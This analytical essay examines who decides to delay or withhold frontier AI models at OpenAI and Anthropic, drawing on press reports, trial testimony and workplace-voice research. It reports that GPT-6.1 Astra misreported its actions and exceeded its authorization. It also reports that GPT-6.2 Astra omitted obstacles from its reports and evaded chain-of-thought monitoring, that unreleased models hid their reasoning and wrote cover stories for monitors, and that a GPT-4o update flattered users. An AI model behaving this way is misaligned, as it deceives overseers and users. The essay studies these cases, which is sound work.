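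The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have its own agents attack its research systems, then repaired the weaknesses they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it considered its safeguards adequate. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later. A pause can therefore end without outsiders knowing, which makes it harder to work out who judged the safeguards adequate, and why.

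### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Where OpenAI's warnings come from also depends on who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few days before the finding on Astra. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. TNW added the denial to its article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

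The dispute may be partly about what counts as a team, since a team could still formally exist after its members get new managers and its leader moves to another job. In its denial, OpenAI named Jain as the head of safety over the separate research areas, but named nobody in charge of Preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI.

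TNW counts this as the third safety group OpenAI has broken up, after its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The unfavorable reading is that nobody below Jain now sees the whole range of risks, and that a cyber expert and a biology expert who are each moderately worried about the same model might never discuss it with each other.

On the favorable reading, specialists who work beside the engineers can get a problem fixed before anyone writes a formal warning. The number of written warnings would probably fall under either reading, because managers stopped them or because engineers had already fixed the problems. Comparing the number of memos before and after July would therefore not show which reading is right.

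The August finding is modest evidence for the favorable reading, because test results on Astra led to a public statement within days of the reported reorganization. But this was only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when cyberattacks were the risk OpenAI was watching most closely. A warning about a risk nobody had been worried about would be a harder test of that reading.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

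Jain explained the shelving in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, which other outlets reported. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain named two failings, deception and acting beyond its authorization. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It would also carry on with a task without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe.

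Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting its actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). The model had improved in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* mentions better writing and less "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete.

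Jain called this a trade-off. A model that stops for permission at every step is safe but irritating, and one that works around obstacles will sometimes bypass a restriction. The tests can measure both tendencies, but somebody has to decide how much overstepping is acceptable in exchange for completing more work.

Both Digital Trends articles credit OpenAI's researchers with finding the problems. This is weak evidence that the decision started with the researchers, since testers see the results first no matter who decides. Neither article describes a researcher recommending against the launch or meeting resistance from a superior. The testers may have argued hard for shelving the model, or they may have only reported two bad scores and left the argument to others.

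None of the accounts of the interview names the SAG, Altman or the board as having made or approved the decision. Rai's article mentions Altman only as one of the industry leaders who had called for slower development that month. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has a role in delaying releases, doesn't appear.

Jain could have made the decision as the chief executive's designee, though OpenAI has not announced such a designation. Jain might equally have passed on a recommendation that Altman accepted, or explained a decision that others had made. If Jain did make the decision, it would be hard to classify as one made by "executives" or "researchers", because Jain manages the specialists who produce the warnings and also speaks for the company.

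### What the announcer reveals

Who announces a delay is weak evidence of who decided on it. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was delaying its open-weight model, one that anyone could download and run, a week before its planned release. The headline of Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report, attributes the delay to an order from Altman, but the article shows only that he announced it. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and that nobody could recall the weights after release. Aidan Clark, the vice president who led the model's team, also posted that OpenAI wanted more time. The two posts fit either Altman overruling a team that wanted to launch or the team asking him for the delay.

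OpenAI's best-known early case of withholding a model was GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first published a small version, then released larger ones in stages until the full model came out that November. This staged release became a standard comparison for later decisions to withhold models. OpenAI had no written threshold to apply to GPT-2, because the Preparedness Framework came more than four years later.

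### Whether a rule required the shelving

The framework might have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra in one way. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI treats misaligned actions by the model as one of two routes to severe cyber harm. It requires safeguards against both, and counts staying within authorized scope as part of that protection. If GPT-6.1 was as capable of cyberattacks as its predecessor, doing worse at staying within scope would have weakened the case that its safeguards were sufficient, and the framework forbids releasing such a model without sufficient safeguards.

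But Jain gave alignment results and a "bar" as the reasons, and is not reported to have cited the framework, a threshold or a finding of insufficient safeguards. Misreporting finished work is a serious fault in a product, but it is not one of the dangerous capabilities the framework sets thresholds for. On the published evidence, no written rule clearly required OpenAI to shelve the model, so the decision was probably a matter of judgment.

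A future tester would have less protection in a case like GPT-6.1 than in one like Astra in August. Anyone who wanted to ignore the Astra finding would have had to explain why a published rule did not apply. An executive who wanted to launch GPT-6.1 in October could have called the two results acceptable without contradicting any public number. Either the people in charge already wanted to stop the launch, or someone persuaded them to.

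OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that he also asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Launching a model that tended to exceed its authorization would have been awkward. OpenAI also had reasons to launch, including a developer conference in San Francisco where it usually presents new products.

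The most plausible account is that OpenAI would not have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without the poor test results. It had planned an October launch, and good scores would presumably have let the launch go ahead. It is less clear that the model's actual scores would have stopped a launch in a quieter month. OpenAI treated the shelving as separate from the training pause then under way, but the same leaders were probably thinking about both.

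### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until the next year.

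GPT-6.2 Astra had a weakness resembling one of the two Jain had described. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

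OpenAI's release decisions therefore did not depend only on whether a model was at least as honest as its predecessor. Perhaps honesty declined much more in GPT-6.1, or its tendency to exceed its authorization was the deciding factor. The people in charge may also have become more willing to accept a decline. The press accounts of the shelving give no scores, so outsiders can't compare the two models, though an OpenAI employee with both sets of results could do so quickly.

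GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so here the framework did require safeguards. OpenAI reported more monitoring and alignment checks. Thezvi credits the company for admitting that the model had reached the threshold, but doubts that the precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

OpenAI shelved only the Astra model of GPT-6.1. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol's prices and performance with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI had evidently sold the smaller 6.1 model while withholding the larger one. According to Engadget, Jain also said that OpenAI would keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it to behave better.

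If GPT-6.2 came from that base, shelving GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI a few weeks of sales and some extra training. A company can accept a loss of that size on its head of safety's advice, without much argument among its executives. Shelving a model for a year while competitors sold something similar would cost far more, and the fact that OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 easily is little evidence that its researchers could get the company to do that.

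## Testimony, leaks and staff accounts

Before OpenAI had its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), it set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor, to review AI systems before release. Outsiders know more about how executives treated this board than about their treatment of any later committee at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the people involved fell out publicly. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, and several of them lost their seats when he returned days later. In spring 2026, former directors and staff testified about the period under oath in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

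### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent. She wanted the company to have safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company, though this comparison doesn't address the India test.

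The New Yorker investigated the test in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to a summary of its findings by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after a board meeting.

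These details are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew Microsoft was considering it. Perhaps the advice came from staff who worked with Microsoft and never told their superiors, or the leaders knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had carried it out. Either way, a director learned by luck of the kind of event the Deployment Safety Board existed to prevent.

Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board in this case rather than overruling it. An overruled committee has at least given advice that someone can later find in the files, but a bypass may leave no such record. Microsoft also had the model and could deploy it, so the board could not stop the test in practice, whatever its written powers were.

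Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan write in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test and reversed itself only after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle.

### What Altman said about approvals

Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one, according to her report. If this is right, the directors had been relying on the chief executive's word for something they could have quickly checked in a document.

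The claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is the most serious because it concerns an attempt to avoid a review altogether. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said in a video deposition shown to the jury in May 2026 that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Hagey had described the same episode a year earlier and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey also reported that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not given that advice.

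Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Molo included this claim in a question to David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

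Murati's sworn claim is narrower than Molo's. She testified that Altman gave her a false reason for skipping the review, which leaves open whether anyone skipped it. As chief technology officer, she was well placed to insist on a review once she caught the error, so this could have been a failed attempt to bypass it. Altman could also have misremembered or misunderstood what a lawyer told him, although Murati described a wider pattern. In testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, she said her concern was "about Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to ...".

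| Claim | Main source | Under oath? | Reply from the company concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it | Campbell | Yes | Microsoft denied it, then reversed itself |
| Altman told directors that the board had approved features it had not approved | Hagey's reporting | No | No specific reply known |
| Altman misreported legal advice about reviewing a new model | Murati | Yes | No specific reply known |
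| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Molo | No, a lawyer's contention | No specific reply known |

Altman testified on 12 May. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he rejected Musk's central charge, that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to steal a charity, and said that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. OpenAI's position is that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well be true, and it would explain why Musk's lawyers chose these episodes out of several years of company history, but it wouldn't make Murati's statement false.

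Murati has an interest too, because she left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a rival company. But she risked prosecution if she lied, and OpenAI could have used its own lawyer to contradict her on a specific point of fact. This makes her testimony stronger evidence than most leaks.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes closing arguments about whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. Musk's lawyers used Altman's dismissal in 2023 to argue that even Altman's own directors had not trusted him. The jury was not asked to rule on the Deployment Safety Board, so a verdict for either side could leave the question of its reviews unresolved.

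Press accounts of sworn evidence can also contain errors. In its account of Altman's testimony, Bloomberg Government reported that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among top executives. Khaleej Times reported that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her evidence better.

### The firing of a chief executive

When the directors dismissed Altman, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner gave more detail on a podcast in 2024, speaking for herself and not under oath. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". According to Silicon UK, she also said that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

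Directors can't delay a launch that they first learn about on social media. They could formally dismiss the chief executive at any time, but Toner's account suggests that they lacked the information to use lesser powers, such as asking him to delay a model for a month. Fortune (2024) quotes her saying that the four who fired him had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

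The quarrel was partly personal. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to try to remove her. Ilya Sutskever, a director who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. His testimony weakens the argument that Toner acted against Altman to keep her seat and found her other reasons afterward.

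The directors did not act to stop a model, so the crisis is poor evidence about any particular release, but it is better evidence about who held real authority. Fortune (2026) reports a text exchange from the days after the firing in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Yet he soon got his job back, after most of OpenAI's employees, many of whom held a financial stake in the company, threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him. Staff pressure on Altman's behalf therefore defeated the directors, who had formal authority over him, and such pressure does not necessarily favor caution.

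### A launch date and a week of tests

Executives can also limit a safety review by setting a launch date that leaves little time for it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on OpenAI's preparations for launching GPT-4o that May. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and members of the safety team felt pressed to rush through a new set of tests to meet it. The company invited employees to a launch celebration before the testing began, and the team did its work in about a week. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

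Both sides could be right. The testers may have completed every test on their list, as OpenAI's reply implies, but had no time to follow up a result that puzzled them. A fixed launch date makes testers less likely to find a danger. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this reduces the testers' real authority before anyone has disagreed with them, and the company's files would contain only results that raised no concern. The Preparedness Framework was then five months old, so the launch was also an early trial of OpenAI's written rules under commercial pressure.

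A year later CNBC spoke with more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the big developers, who described increasingly tight timelines and a fear of falling behind. The report, which NBC Los Angeles carried as *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, includes a February 2025 memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI employees to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products". The memo gives no order about any model, but a tester who reads it knows that a recommendation to delay is likely to be unwelcome.

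The same report contains a rare admission from OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, which it released in April 2025 even though some expert testers had flagged that the model's behavior felt "off". "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote afterwards. The update flattered users excessively, and OpenAI soon withdrew it.

This is close to an override, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, but after users had noticed the problem, when silence would have looked worse. The testers' doubts rested on an impression, while other measurements favored launching, so the decision was not obviously reckless at the time. Like most such accounts, OpenAI's statement does not identify who heard those doubts and launched anyway.

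### What employees told Axios in November 2026

Mills's report of 24 November 2026 is the broadest recent account of disagreement inside the two companies. According to Mills, many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. Her sources said that these models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

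The sources disagree on a remedy. Some insiders think researchers can fix the control problem, while those who want to end training doubt it. Mills mentions reserving the best models for internal use, and a variant in which outsiders would benefit from them through science or business products but have no direct access.

Leaders' public positions are closer to the employees' than the charge of being out of touch suggests. Anthropic's head of alignment, quoting Amodei, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. The clearest difference is over whether to stop development. Six days after Mills's report, Amodei said halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe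 it could not build AI safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some of Mills's sources apparently believe that point has already come.

More than two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind, but the two companies have thousands of employees, and some of the sources were outside the companies. Their accounts can establish that the debate exists but not how many employees hold each view, so the word "many" in the report is hard to check. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* points out that Mills names no employee and includes no response from executives to the specific fear that they would put profit first.

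Anonymous sources also have aims. An employee who has lost an argument inside the company may hope that Congress will reopen it, and Representative Greg Casar quickly said that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". Another source might want to help the company, because a model too powerful to release makes its developer sound impressive to investors. Anthropic had gone public five days before the report. If anyone did have that aim, it didn't obviously work, since the company's shares fell below their offering price in early trading on the day of the report.

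Mills describes arguments about future policy, which is the most important limit on what her account shows about who decides. She does not report that a team recommended withholding a particular model and that an executive refused. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it will stop releasing frontier models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that OpenAI began offering a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the report appeared. So employees' fears had not led to a general halt by late November, though they may have influenced smaller decisions, such as the delay to Anthropic's pretraining.

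### A letter that the executives signed

Employees had already expressed some of this concern openly in "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter to the US government that had 1,386 signatures by Infobae's count. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

The petition signed by more than a thousand employees is poor evidence that staff pressured their leaders, because the signatories include Amodei and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Employees took little risk in signing a letter that their own leaders supported, and those leaders did not need persuading. The signatories also did not ask either company to withhold a model, so an executive could sign in July and approve a launch in August without contradicting himself.

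It would help to know who wrote the first draft of the letter and in what order people signed, because the final list of names doesn't show whether executives followed their staff or some employees followed the executives. Researchers may have circulated the letter for weeks before any executive joined, or executives may have been among the first to sign.

### A chief scientist proposes limits

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction.

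Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models scoring below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

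OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they reach a safety milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He did not specify the first limit or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

A perplexity limit would move the decision to an earlier stage and to different people. Testers look for dangerous behavior once there is a model to examine, and they have to persuade others that what they found is serious. Perplexity can be measured during pretraining, so if developers had agreed on a limit in advance, whoever runs the training could see from a chart when to stop, without a tester having to persuade anyone. This would pause training but leave open what to do with models above the limit.

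thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that the score covers only pretraining. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score much the same, although almost three years separate them and the later model is far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. It would also have been no help with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved for deceptive behavior and for exceeding its authorization. Comparison between companies is difficult too. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki did allow for other measurements alongside perplexity.

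The proposal is hard to classify as coming from leadership or research staff, because he is both a researcher who worries that monitoring will not keep up with capability and one of the most senior people at OpenAI. He writes "I argue" when making the proposal and "we at OpenAI" when expressing the hope that it will lead to shared standards. He adds that publishing the scores "took some consideration" because they show competitors where OpenAI stands, so someone at the company weighed the commercial cost and accepted it. Altman publicly endorsed the essay, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

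OpenAI has not so far committed to a limit or a stop. If it later stopped a training run at a limit like this, observers could call the decision top-down, because a senior leader proposed the rule and the chief executive backed it, or bottom-up, because the chief scientist was passing on what his researchers had learned about their models. Choosing between these descriptions would require knowing whether Altman would have accepted a limit without Pachocki's advocacy, and whether Pachocki would have proposed one without his researchers' findings.

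### Which decisions become public

People who leave a company differ from those who stay. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, and InfoMoney's *Pesquisador deixa Anthropic e acusa empresas de IA* (2026) reports his accusation that the companies were gambling with people's lives. He could speak freely partly because he had left. Colleagues who shared his worries but thought they could do more from inside had reason to keep quiet, as did those who disagreed with him. For years OpenAI also used restrictive exit agreements that discouraged former employees from criticizing it.

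Isaac and Conger (2026) report in *Apocalipse da IA* that a researcher's public departure from Anthropic, evidently Coxon's, put the dangers of AI on the companies' agenda. If so, leaving probably gave him more influence than a memo would have, but only over the general discussion. His departure did not by itself keep any model off the market.

The selection matters even more for decisions about single models. Suppose testers at a company raise twenty warnings over several years, and executives accept sixteen and reject four. An accepted warning gives nobody a reason to complain, so it has perhaps a 5% chance of reaching a journalist, while a rejected one has a 50% chance. On average, 0.8 accepted warnings and two rejected ones would become public. About 71% of the warnings outsiders hear about would then be rejected ones, even though the company accepts 80% of all warnings.

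These rates are invented, but leaks and lawsuits probably do err in that direction. Company announcements err in the opposite direction, because a company has more reason to publicize a warning it heeded than one it rejected. Averaging the two kinds of source would not give the true rate, since nobody knows how strong either bias is. The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 is one of the few known cases of a quiet warning that worked, and the report that made it public reflected well on the chief executive.

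The disputes over the Deployment Safety Board, the week of tests for GPT-4o and the update of April 2025 all concern models that a company released. They show how a warning or a review can fail, but they show much less about who is responsible when a company withholds a model. An executive who withheld a model against a committee's advice would upset a different group of employees, those in sales and product teams. No account of an executive doing this has surfaced from OpenAI or Anthropic. It may never have happened, or employees may have kept quiet because they could expect little sympathy for telling a newspaper that their company was too careful.

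## Leadership and whether staff raise warnings

In the invented case, the launch stopped only because the lead tester kept objecting after the head of research ignored him. Many people in his position would have given up or never written. Researchers have studied why some employees speak up and others don't, mostly in hospitals, factories and restaurants. None of the main studies took place at an AI company, but they help in interpreting a file with many warnings, or none, when working out who held back a model.

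### More errors on better-led wards

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, who found that hospital units with more highly rated nurse managers tended to have more detected drug errors. She had expected well-led units to make fewer. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units. The correlation between a unit's rating of its nurse manager's coaching and its detected error rate was 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

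Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The correlation between errors and coaching supports this, because it was higher for errors that investigators knew of only from voluntary reports (0.79) than for errors they also found in the charts (0.31, which could easily be chance with eight units). A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and that ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

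Edmondson's sample of eight units is very small, and she accepts that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light. Units with good managers also do not always report more errors. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe found that teams with careful habits reported fewer errors, especially where nurses trusted their manager.

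A company may have few warnings on file because its models are safe or because staff are afraid to report the problems they notice. Suppose testers at one company notice 20 serious problems in a year and report 40% of them, while testers at another notice ten and report 90%. The first company would have eight warnings on file and the second nine, although testers at the first noticed twice as many problems.

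### Fear, futility and politeness

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, devised a measure of team psychological safety and applied it to 51 teams in a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, and those that learned more performed better. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* explains that Edmondson distinguished this belief from closeness, because members of a close team may suppress disagreement. Testers who like each other and their manager could therefore still fail to raise warnings.

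It matters here whether this belief depends on the chief executive. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that her hospital result was "not an 'organizational culture' effect" but belonged to groups of roughly four to 20 people, and had much to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. If the same is true in AI companies, a testing team could be afraid to speak up under a cautious chief executive, or outspoken under a reckless one. But *Speaking up to higher-ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) found that employees blamed leaders two to five levels above them for making it seem risky or pointless to speak up nearly as often as they blamed their immediate bosses. Testers with a kind manager may therefore still stay silent if they believe the chief executive has already made up her mind.

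In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for business degrees. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once kept quiet with a superior about an issue they considered important. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued. The students volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so the 85% is not a reliable estimate for employees in general.

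The issue people most often kept quiet about was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with how the organization worked, at 35%. One man at a nonprofit said that when the research process had holes in it, "we generally don't say anything" to the project directors. Most of those who could speak about only some issues were comfortable discussing specific tasks but not wider concerns about the organization. By analogy, a tester at an AI company may readily report that a model broke into a network in 12 of 20 attempts but keep quiet about his belief that the launch schedule is reckless or that the head of research doesn't understand the result, leaving those objections out of the company's files.

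People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. In a meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that psychological safety was more closely related to whether people withheld concerns, while the belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to whether they spoke up. Reassuring testers that nobody will punish them may therefore do little if they have never seen a warning change a launch. Measurement is weak across this field. Liu and colleagues (2024), whose review is described in Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, judged one three-item scale the most rigorous available, but researchers had used it in only five of 238 samples.

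Employees who are close to their leader aren't necessarily more likely to raise warnings. MacMillan et al. (2020) expected employees who had a good relationship with their leader to send more information about threats, but found that they sent less. Higher-ranking employees were more likely to give such messages priority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders. Based on this research, their rank should make them more willing to warn the chief executive, but a good relationship with him might make them less willing.

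### What a manager's openness changes

The scale that Liu and colleagues rated highly comes from Detert and Burris (2007), who ran two studies in a chain of casual restaurants. They first surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Employees spoke up more when their manager was open to ideas, apparently in large part because they felt safe. In the second study, openness mattered most for employees whom their managers rated as good performers. But the effects were modest. Leaders' behavior explained an extra 6% of the variation in speaking up in the first study and 2% in the second, which controlled for how much people had spoken up before. Speaking up was linked more to managers actively asking for criticism than to an open-door policy.

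Surveys show less about what people do when a superior gives a dangerous order, but two experiments with nurses tested this. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one went to give the drug, which was actually harmless, before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the test in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, but used a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues. Sixteen of 18 did not comply. Neither experiment assigned nurses at random to different conditions, and attitudes to doctors may have changed in the intervening decade. Still, knowing the drug and being able to consult colleagues seem more likely to explain the difference than greater courage.

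AI testers usually know more about a model than the executive who wants to launch it, so they resemble the nurses in the later experiment. But secrecy could put them in the position of the nurses in the earlier one. If a company lets only three people see a dangerous result, each of them has only two colleagues to ask whether the result is as bad as it looks.

### From restaurants to AI companies

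Psych Safety notes that Detert and Burris thought their effects might be unusually small, because restaurant staff could take their skills to "the store down the street". They expected a manager's openness to matter more where employees found it hard to leave. Competitors would hire many AI researchers immediately, but researchers who leave may lose millions of dollars in unvested shares. An early employee whose shares have already vested risks much less by annoying superiors than someone who joined last year on a four-year vesting schedule.

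Testers who own shares in the company also have a financial stake in the releases they recommend for or against. Edmondson's nurses had no such stake when they reported errors. If a delay lowers the company's value by 1%, a tester with $2 million in stock loses $20,000. The tester may consider that a small loss, and investors don't always punish caution, as the rise in Anthropic's shares after it delayed a training run suggests.

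Researchers who could easily leave can credibly threaten to do so, and some observers believe this contributed to OpenAI's August pause. But *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) found that among 499 restaurant managers, an intention to leave was linked to how much they spoke up, and its title implies that people may stop trying to improve a company before they resign. A tester who has accepted a job at a competitor might reasonably leave it to others to raise concerns about the next launch.

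Most of this research also concerns remarks that staff choose to make. Finding dangers is a tester's job, so testers are probably much less likely to stay silent about test results than restaurant workers are about kitchen procedures. The difference probably shrinks when a tester goes beyond reporting results and opposes the launch. A survey could check this, but no large AI company appears to have published one that asks its staff whether they feel able to oppose a release.

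### Exit agreements and rules for raising concerns

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused even though his shares made up most of his net worth. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known of the clause allowing it.

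Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, in which case his signature is weak evidence of who made the decision. If he did know what they said, he had approved a rule that made it costly for staff to warn the public.

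The agreements applied to people who were leaving, but they could also weaken warnings from people who stayed. A chief executive has more reason to listen to a researcher who could resign and explain why in public. Under the old terms, a researcher who did so risked losing most of his savings, and both he and the chief executive would have known that.

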